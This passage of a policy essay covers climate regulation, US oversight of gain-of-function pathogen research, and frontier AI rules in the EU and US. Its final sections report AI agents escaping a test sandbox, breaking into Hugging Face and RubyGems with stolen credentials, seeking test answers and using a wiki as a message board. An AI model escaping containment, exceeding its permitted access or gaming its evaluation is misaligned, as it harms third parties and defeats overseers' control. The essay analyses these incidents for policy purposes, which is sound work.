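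Domestic rules lasted longer because officials had to give legal reasons for removing them. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 the EPA issued its endangerment finding, a formal conclusion that these gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding obliged the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles and supported its rules for other sources. Trump's first administration weakened several of those rules but left the finding in place.

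In February 2026 the EPA repealed its endangerment finding and the greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. Its 2025 proposal had also disputed the science, but the agency based the final repeal mainly on the argument that the Clean Air Act never gave it the power to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. The agency's choice of argument suggests that the scientific record still constrained officials who doubted it, since judges would have examined any claim that the gases were harmless. But the legal argument could also do more lasting damage to the rules than a scientific one. If the courts accept it, a later administration that believes in the hazard will need a new law from Congress, because better evidence won't be enough to restore the finding.

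The repeal could also weaken companies' legal protection. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a federal lawsuit against power companies over their emissions because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating them. If the EPA has no such power, opponents can argue that the courts should hear these cases. A company that doubts a hazard may therefore prefer a mild federal rule to none.

Rules that work through profit are also vulnerable to a change of government. In July 2025 Congress shortened the tax credits for new wind and solar projects. However, existing Texas wind farms continued to earn money, so their owners had no reason to take them down.

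## Gain-of-function research: pauses imposed on a divided profession

American rules on risky pathogen research have also changed with the party in power. In May 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden administration policy one day before it was due to take effect. But many of those who doubted the need for such rules were leading experts on the pathogens, and other experts in the field wanted stricter rules.

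In biology, "gain of function" means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of this research has nothing to do with dangerous germs. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, found more than 20,000 papers that used the phrase in their title or abstract, and judged that only 145 concerned dangerous work. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, scientists do this work to try to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. Experts disagree about how likely an altered pathogen is to escape and how much the research helps.

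### The influenza pause of 2012

The dispute became public in late 2011, when two research groups wanted to publish studies in which they had made a bird flu virus spread between mammals. The strain, H5N1, had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, first recommended that the journals leave out some details. In March 2012 it reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the rules that followed.

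In January 2012 the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop work of this kind for 60 days. They still defended the work as safe and important, and said they were responding to an "intense public debate". Unlike the leaders of the recombinant DNA pause in the 1970s, who had been worried about their own experiments, the researchers accepted a restriction on work they thought safe. It probably helped that they had written the restriction themselves and expected it to be short.

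The pause lasted a year. Three of the principal researchers argued that the conditions for restarting "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", and in January 2013 the original signatories and one other scientist declared it over. The people bound by the pause had decided when to end it, and a critic who thought it too early had no way to prevent it. Still, they had waited about six times as long as they first promised, and their pause covered researchers in more than one country, which a rule about American grants could not do.

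Officials used the time to write such a rule. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, began requiring its own approval, above the level of the funding agency, for research expected to make H5N1 spread between mammals. One of the seven conditions was that the virus could arise naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. If a pathogen is very unlikely to arise naturally, studying it does little to prepare for a real outbreak, and the research becomes the most likely source of one. Scientists can accept that reasoning even if they disagree about how often laboratories have accidents.

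### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014, American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria in place of inactivated ones, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these lapses involved an enhanced pathogen, but they became a trigger event because they happened at institutions that should have had the best safety procedures in the country.

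Two groups of scientists responded with opposing statements. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and a comparison with safer methods. Scientists for Science, which included the lead researchers of both flu studies, answered that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". It added that the risks and benefits are hard to assess because the results are often unexpected.

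The lapses had weakened the claim that laboratories are safe, but not the claim that the research is useful. The point about surprises also undermines the case of the people who made it, because nobody can promise that an experiment's product will be harmless if nobody can foresee what it will be. The Cambridge group had a different problem, which was that it made the return to work depend on an assessment that might not be possible.

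On 17 October 2014 the White House paused funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause applied to every federal agency, so a scientist turned away by one could not go to another. The head of a funding agency could waive it for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", which ruled out even necessary research if it could wait for the new policy. But the waiver also let an agency decide whether a project it was funding deserved an exception.

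The pause ended for HHS in December 2017, more than three years after it began. It stayed in force for any other agency that had not set up its own review process.

### Why the risk-benefit assessment settled little

The government commissioned the kind of assessment the Cambridge group had asked for. Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered it in April 2016, and the National Academies held two international symposia. The advisory board published its recommendations that May.

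Weighing the risks of this research against its benefits can leave the two sides as divided as before, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that ten laboratories do the research for ten years, and that an escape that started a pandemic would kill 10 million people. A critic puts the chance of such an escape at 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year, and a defender puts it at 1 in 10 million. The critic therefore expects 100,000 deaths and the defender expects 100. Even if they agree that the research will save 1,000 lives through better vaccines, the critic should still oppose it and the defender should still support it. Analysts can count laboratory lapses, but they have much less evidence about how often a lapse would start a pandemic.

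It is also hard to estimate how dangerous a pathogen would be. Godbold and colleagues point out that scientists cannot currently tell, even from a virus's whole genome, whether it could cause a human pandemic. The research's benefits are at least as uncertain, since they consist largely of knowledge that nobody has yet.

The advisory board recommended that a project's potential risks be "justified" by its potential benefits to society, but did not set a numerical limit. It also recommended other conditions, such as that no safer method would work equally well. Epstein notes that the benefits did not have to be specific or likely, so a reviewer could treat possible gains in knowledge as justifying almost any risk. The board kept a version of the "No Blue Sky" principle, which limited this danger. But reviewers would now have to weigh risks against benefits for each proposal, with the same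 disagreements about both.

### Four reviews in seven years

HHS's 2017 framework applied to research reasonably anticipated to produce an enhanced pathogen that was likely to be highly transmissible, capable of uncontrollable spread and highly virulent in people. Earlier rules had listed particular pathogens, but this one depended on what the research would create, whatever the scientists started with. Some researchers objected that they could not know a pathogen's properties before doing the experiment. Epstein replies that a rule intended to prevent a risk has to apply before anyone takes it.

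The framework also left room for interpretation. The advisory board had wanted a review of every study that would produce such a pathogen. The White House's guidance exempted surveillance and vaccine production, even when that work made a pathogen more dangerous. HHS then described the conditions for approval as criteria it would "consider", which may have let reviewers weigh one against another.

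By 2024 the department had reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded a third without its riskiest parts, and rejected the fourth. The low number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Some may have worked at the same place, but they probably represented tens of institutions. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was not being reviewed, and finds neither possibility reassuring.

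These figures are consistent with everyone having acted honestly. A scientist who sincerely thinks a virus will stay mild has no reason to report the project, and a grant officer who agrees has no reason to refer it. Scientists may also have avoided proposing work that would need a long review, in which case the framework had more effect than the count suggests. A rule that relies on people to classify their own work will usually catch fewer of those who doubt the hazard, even when they are honest, because classifying the work requires judging its danger.

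Other counts have depended just as heavily on who did the counting. In 2014 officials checked a few hundred projects on the 15 pathogens then covered by the rules on dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse to cause harm. They found only a handful that needed special attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*.

#### The dispute over Wuhan

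The best-known dispute about classification concerns bat coronavirus research that the NIH helped fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that the original grant fell outside the 2014 pause and that its renewal fell outside the 2017 framework. Both times, it required the institute to stop and tell the NIH if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original.

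At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein traces this argument to two meanings of the term. Paul meant research that makes a virus more harmful, which Epstein thinks the Wuhan work did. Fauci meant research that required a special review, and the NIH had decided that the Wuhan work did not need one. Epstein thinks the NIH was entitled to decide this because the definition called for subjective judgement.

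A critic can say that the NIH would not have needed the condition in the grant unless someone had anticipated a more dangerous virus, while a defender can say that it was a sensible precaution against a result that nobody expected. Either way, the NIH both funded the research and decided whether the rule applied to it.

Whether the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory is a separate question. Many virologists think it passed to people from an animal at a market, while others suspect it came from the institute. Neither account has definitive evidence. The NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have produced it.

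### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on pandemic pathogens. It would have covered more experiments than the earlier rules did, but it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

Both camps largely welcomed the new policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter limits, gave it an A minus. Lipsitch found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, was also positive, though she said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Epstein was more critical because the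 policy had dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle.

Universities and other institutions began to prepare well before they had to. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (Gillum, 2025) reports that they searched their research for affected projects, rewrote their procedures and trained staff. Some converted laboratories to higher levels of containment. They had 84 pages of official guidance to work from. Early preparation suggests that institutions supported the policy, although one that disliked it would also have prepared, to protect its grants.

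### The order of May 2025

Executive Order 14292, issued on 5 May 2025, halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It also rescinded the 2024 policy and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement. Gillum complains that the order left unclear whether the rules from 2014 and 2017 still applied, so institutions that had spent months preparing for one policy did not know which rules to follow.

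The NIH acted on the order in a notice dated 18 June. *Implementation Update* (2025) stated that the NIH would end its support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend its support for the rest. It would not consider exceptions, which the 2014 pause had allowed. Grant holders had until 30 June to search their own work for anything the NIH had missed.

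The order's definition listed seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The government had applied nearly the same list since 2012, but only to 15 pathogens and toxins, whose researchers were used to assessing such risks. The order extended the list to every infectious agent or toxin, if the research could have "significant societal consequences". It also omitted a phrase that had exempted some research on immunity with a clinical or agricultural justification.

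Godbold and colleagues write that scientists and the NIH's own policy office reportedly struggled to apply these criteria uniformly. An incident at the NIH fits that account. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might meet the definition, then "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding which ones did, according to an NIH post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. The staff may have been resisting the order, or they may have thought the words "significant societal consequences" required them to use their judgement.

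The broader reading covered far more research than the 2017 framework had. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and other diseases, reported more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. It also cited a letter in which Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous new outbreak. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translation of a report in *Science*, explains that some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

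### What replaced the 2024 policy

The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months after the order's deadline. The United States Government (2026) now bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might turn out to be dangerous can receive funding only after an independent board reviews it and recommends that it go ahead. The table shows how the scope of the rules has changed.

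| Rule | Pathogens covered | Effect on covered research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 dual-use policy | 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Funding agency reviews it |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No funding without a waiver |
| 2017 framework | Any that would become highly transmissible and virulent in people | HHS reviews it |
| 2024 policy (never in force) | Over 100 listed, plus any that might gain pandemic potential | Extra review |
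| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Funding suspended or ended |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Funding banned; possible cases go to an independent board |

The independent board responds to an old complaint that funding agencies assess their own work. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that they would no longer do so. The government will name the board's members, and the board must report its recommendations every year, which partly provides the openness that Lipsitch had found lacking in 2024. The board was due to be in place by late October 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the board was in place and agencies had issued detailed guidance, which was due in November.

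The system still begins with self-reporting. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition, and their institution must certify the answer. The board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say do not meet it. Those who break the rules can lose existing grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The penalties can also apply to someone who fails to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly.

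The definitions remain loose. The policy forbids research with "a substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes and requires review of research that "could potentially" lead to one, but it gives no figure to separate the two. The harm could be a pandemic or lost trade in a farm product. Lipsitch said the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

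The same vague wording can cause both errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that declaring a project costs a laboratory $300,000 in paperwork, delay and the chance of refusal, while staying silent and then failing an audit costs it $5 million in grants. Under a clear definition, an auditor would object to 2% of harmless projects and 90% of risky ones. Under a vague one, an auditor would object to 30% of each kind.

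| Definition | Project | Expected penalty for silence, 25% audited | Expected penalty for silence, 10% audited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Harmless | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Clear | Risky | $1,125,000 | $450,000 |
| Vague | Either | $375,000 | $150,000 |

With the clear definition, laboratories declare only the risky projects, even if the board audits just a tenth of proposals. With the vague one, they declare everything if the board audits a quarter of proposals and nothing if it audits a tenth. They may also drop a harmless project that isn't worth $300,000 to them. Hiring more inspectors can't fix this, because they have to use the same definition.

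#### Research that federal money doesn't reach

All these rules work mainly through research grants. A president can refuse to fund an experiment, but Epstein explains that the executive branch cannot control privately funded research without authority from a statute. The 2026 policy goes about as far as grants allow. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field and report each year any privately funded work that meets the definitions, but it does not have to stop that work. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. Refusing may count against them if they later apply for funds, but a company that never plans to apply has little reason to comply.

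Foreign research is even harder to control. The new policy bans funding for research in countries of concern and allows it elsewhere only with adequate oversight. This keeps American money out of risky foreign laboratories but gives up some influence over them. The NIH could tell the Wuhan institute to stop and report because the NIH was funding the project, but it has no such power over a laboratory that another government funds.

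The policy also does not cover most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, until someone proposes to make one. A White House group will monitor how AI affects this work.

### Whether the order cost cooperation

Gillum warned in 2025 that the order's vague definitions, abrupt deadline and "politically charged rhetoric" could undermine trust and buy-in. Some of the people whose support the government needed most have since become more critical. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order when it came out, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but by the summer of 2026 he feared that the resulting policy could be too strict or too lax. Gronvall, who had applauded the 2024 policy, thought the new one was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases.

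Scientific societies objected too. In a letter to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said the suspensions would make the country more vulnerable to disease. ASM (2026) later said it supported strong oversight but the new policy defined its categories too broadly.

These complaints are mostly about what the rules cover, so they don't show how much the tone or speed mattered. The societies might have objected just as strongly to a polite ban with a long notice period. The government can also argue that its slower, more consultative predecessors reviewed four projects in seven years, and that another long consultation would have let the same people narrow the rules again. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presents the ban as fulfilling a promise to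 the public, whose trust also matters.

The NIH has meanwhile taken a very different approach to a new general biosafety policy. Before drafting it, the agency held six regional listening sessions and smaller meetings, and collected comments online. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) then gave the public two months to respond to the draft. The policy would replace the guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA debate, cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. If the research on fair procedure applies here, scientists should be more candid under this policy than under the ban. But they would also have less to lose from candour, so simply comparing the two would exaggerate the effect of the consultation.

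The number of suspended projects is a poor measure of cooperation, since the NIH cut off the funding itself. Better measures would be how many projects institutions reported in June 2025 that the NIH had not already found, and how often audits under the new policy overturn a scientist's answer. Researchers could also send the same fictional proposals to several institutions and to officials. If people with no stake in a proposal classify it differently from one another, the definition is at fault. If they agree about the fictional proposals but are more lenient with similar projects of their own, the cause is more likely self-interest or disbelief in the risk.

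Godbold and colleagues think uncertainty is probably making scientists hesitate to submit important proposals. A drop in grant applications that began after the 2025 order and did not appear in neighbouring fields with similar budgets would support this view. How to judge the drop would depend on which proposals had disappeared. The order was meant to discourage work that makes flu viruses more transmissible, but even people who want strict limits would have little reason to welcome the loss of tuberculosis research.

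## AI rules so far: who has accepted them, who has resisted, and why

The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research applies to scientists through their grants. Frontier AI developers get their money from customers and investors, so governments have had to use ordinary law or ask for promises. By December 2026, the European Union (EU), California and New York had passed laws with penalties, and the White House had persuaded six companies to sign a page of voluntary commitments. The companies facing the most serious inquiries say they believe the hazard is real, so the record is limited evidence of how doubters respond to rules.

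### What the rules require

| Rule | Main duties | Who must obey | Maximum penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most advanced, also test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Anyone offering such a model in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
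| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | Six companies that signed | None | September 2026 |

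The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider has to document its model, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the European Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

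Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise them for departing from it. Because the law doesn't specify how safe a model must be, a developer that doubts the risk has a reason to promise little. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Hochul negotiated the maximum fine down to $3 million from the $30 million the legislature had approved.

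The sceptical firm in the first example would comply only if it expected to lose more than $29.5 million in fines. If its turnover were $30 billion, the EU could fine it up to $900 million, and a 3.3% chance of the full fine would be enough to make it comply. California's $1 million fine would not be enough, even if the state caught every breach, unless the state could count thirty violations.

### What developers signed and what they refused

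Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice as a ready-made way for companies to comply with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Developers so had good commercial reasons to sign, whatever they thought of the risk. Twenty-one companies signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

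| Developer | What its leaders say about catastrophic risk | EU code | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Serious | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Serious | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Serious | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Serious | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Mixed | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang calls extinction fears nonsense | Not on the list | Signed |

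Meta is the clearest example of refusal. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Although Yann LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist, Kaplan objected to the rule, not to the idea that AI is dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the same month that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

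xAI did nearly the opposite of what a doubter would do. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks, which applies only to the most advanced models, and refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, calling the copyright provisions an overreach. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has long said that AI could be catastrophic, so his company's choice fits his stated beliefs. It also suggests that copyright was a larger obstacle to signing than disagreement about the hazard.

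No major Chinese developer is on the list either. These companies may still comply with the Act in other ways, and the Commission can act against any that offer models in the EU. But several of them publish open-weight models, which no order can fully recall.

#### The White House Accord

Huang and Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. They should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

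These commitments have some substance, since an outside auditor with real access could learn things a company would much rather keep private. But the Accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

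Huang could sign without giving up his 0% estimate, because the listed risks include hacking, which he already takes seriously. Nvidia also sells software for restraining agents and depends on Washington for export licences, so refusing could have hurt its business. Meta had similar reasons, having just disclosed a testing incident of its own. The Accord shows that doubters will accept safety measures under some conditions, but it doesn't show which condition mattered most. A regulator could learn more by checking in a year whether Nvidia and Meta have hired the auditors.

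The participants read the Accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which fit his view that they didn't need a new law. The text allows for later "laws or regulations", so both men could sign or praise it without conceding anything.

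#### Resistance before a law and disputes after it

Developers have fought state rules mostly before the rules passed. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU code as complying with the state's rules. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature, became the first target of Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman later signed the White House Accord for OpenAI, which shows that a company can publicly support safety commitments while one of its leaders funds efforts to defeat people who would make them compulsory.

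The first prominent dispute after SB 53 took effect was over how to interpret a developer's own framework. A developer that writes its own standard can usually interpret it in a way that it meets. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied.

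Amodei thinks recruitment puts pressure on developers even without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This would work on a sceptical company too, since it needs engineers even if it doubts the risk. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, and it doesn't distinguish companies that adopted a practice from those that only advertised it.

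### Europe starts to enforce

The European Commission could not punish breaches of the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Digital SME Alliance, a small-business group, described Europe's response as "silence" in a Tech Policy Press article.

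Officials had told the same outlet that they wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, calls the supervision before that date very cooperative. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests, most of which were not already talking to the AI Office informally.

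The European Commission's tone hardened in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

Even so, before the Commission orders changes under the Act, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the company. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. A sceptical company could use this dialogue to propose cheaper safeguards without admitting that the hazard exists. But as on Georges Bank, it could also dispute a finding it privately accepts.

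The Act's rule on reporting incidents has already caused trouble. On the same day as Regnier's warning, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but doesn't make entirely clear how serious they must be, so OpenAI may have broken the rule or read it narrowly in good faith. The same difficulty left only four projects under review in seven years of gain-of-function oversight.

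In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market and exempts some research and testing before that point, and several of the break-ins began in internal tests. On 5 December Yicai relayed a report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The report is third-hand, and opening an investigation wouldn't establish a breach.

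If the Commission acts, it will test the law on two companies that signed the code and say AI could be catastrophic, but still did not keep their agents contained. A company that doubts the risk might have tested its agents less and so had fewer such accidents, or it might have had the same accidents and never looked for them.

#### The delay to the high-risk rules

The EU has meanwhile postponed rules on more ordinary harms. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

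The delay affected duties on risks that few people dispute, such as biased hiring software, while the duties on disputed catastrophic risks stayed in force. Disbelief alone therefore doesn't explain it. The high-risk rules apply to far more companies, many of them small, and the technical standards those rules needed were not ready. The rules for the most advanced models apply to a handful of companies that already do much of what the rules require. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think present harms matter more than extinction, have reason to consider these priorities backwards.

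### Washington against the states

American doubters have put more effort into stopping state laws than into breaking them. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so overriding California's or New York's laws takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

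The Senate vote is poor evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic AI risk, because many wanted to protect children, artists or their states' powers. As in the Byrd-Hagel vote on climate, senators who disagreed about the hazard could support the same text, though this time the result favored regulation.

Developers also have reason to want federal rules, because one national standard would cost less to follow than fifty state ones. A company that doubts the hazard may therefore accept a mild federal law if that law overrides stricter state ones. If it expects Congress to pass no AI rules of its own, an override without a federal standard is even better for it.

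Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want a much stronger federal rule. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that they introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that maximum, a single violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million. This would change the decision of the sceptical firm in the first example if the firm saw at least a one-in-three chance of paying.

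### The push to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from people at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 within the week (Willison, 2026). Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it.

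The letter's request is more modest than its title implies, because preparing to slow AI development doesn't commit anyone to slowing it. OpenAI said in a company statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". Someone who thinks that point will never come loses only the resources spent preparing, much like the sceptic who accepts a conditional rule. But a strategic doubter might expect the government to use whatever tools it builds.

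Amodei asked for more in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

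Part 2 followed on 30 November and outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

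Doubters have much less reason to oppose some of these principles than others. The first three mostly produce evidence, and the fourth overlaps with the one restriction on AI research that Narayanan said he would consider. The fifth, pacing the whole frontier, is the hardest for doubters to accept because it delays useful products based on a disputed forecast. An advocate who needed sceptical votes could separate it from the rest.

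Opponents also object to who is proposing the plan. Sacks called it regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Mowshowitz (2026), who is more worried about the risks, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

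### Whether 2026 produced a trigger event

The strongest candidate is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in what it thought was a sealed environment. The agents escaped, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). About 700 agents were involved over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets and seemed to want the answers to the test. METR, which investigated, thought their main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

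#### What changed

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training. OpenAI published a technical report in August, Anthropic reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems, and Meta also reported an incident. These disclosures gave outsiders evidence about containment that no required test had produced.

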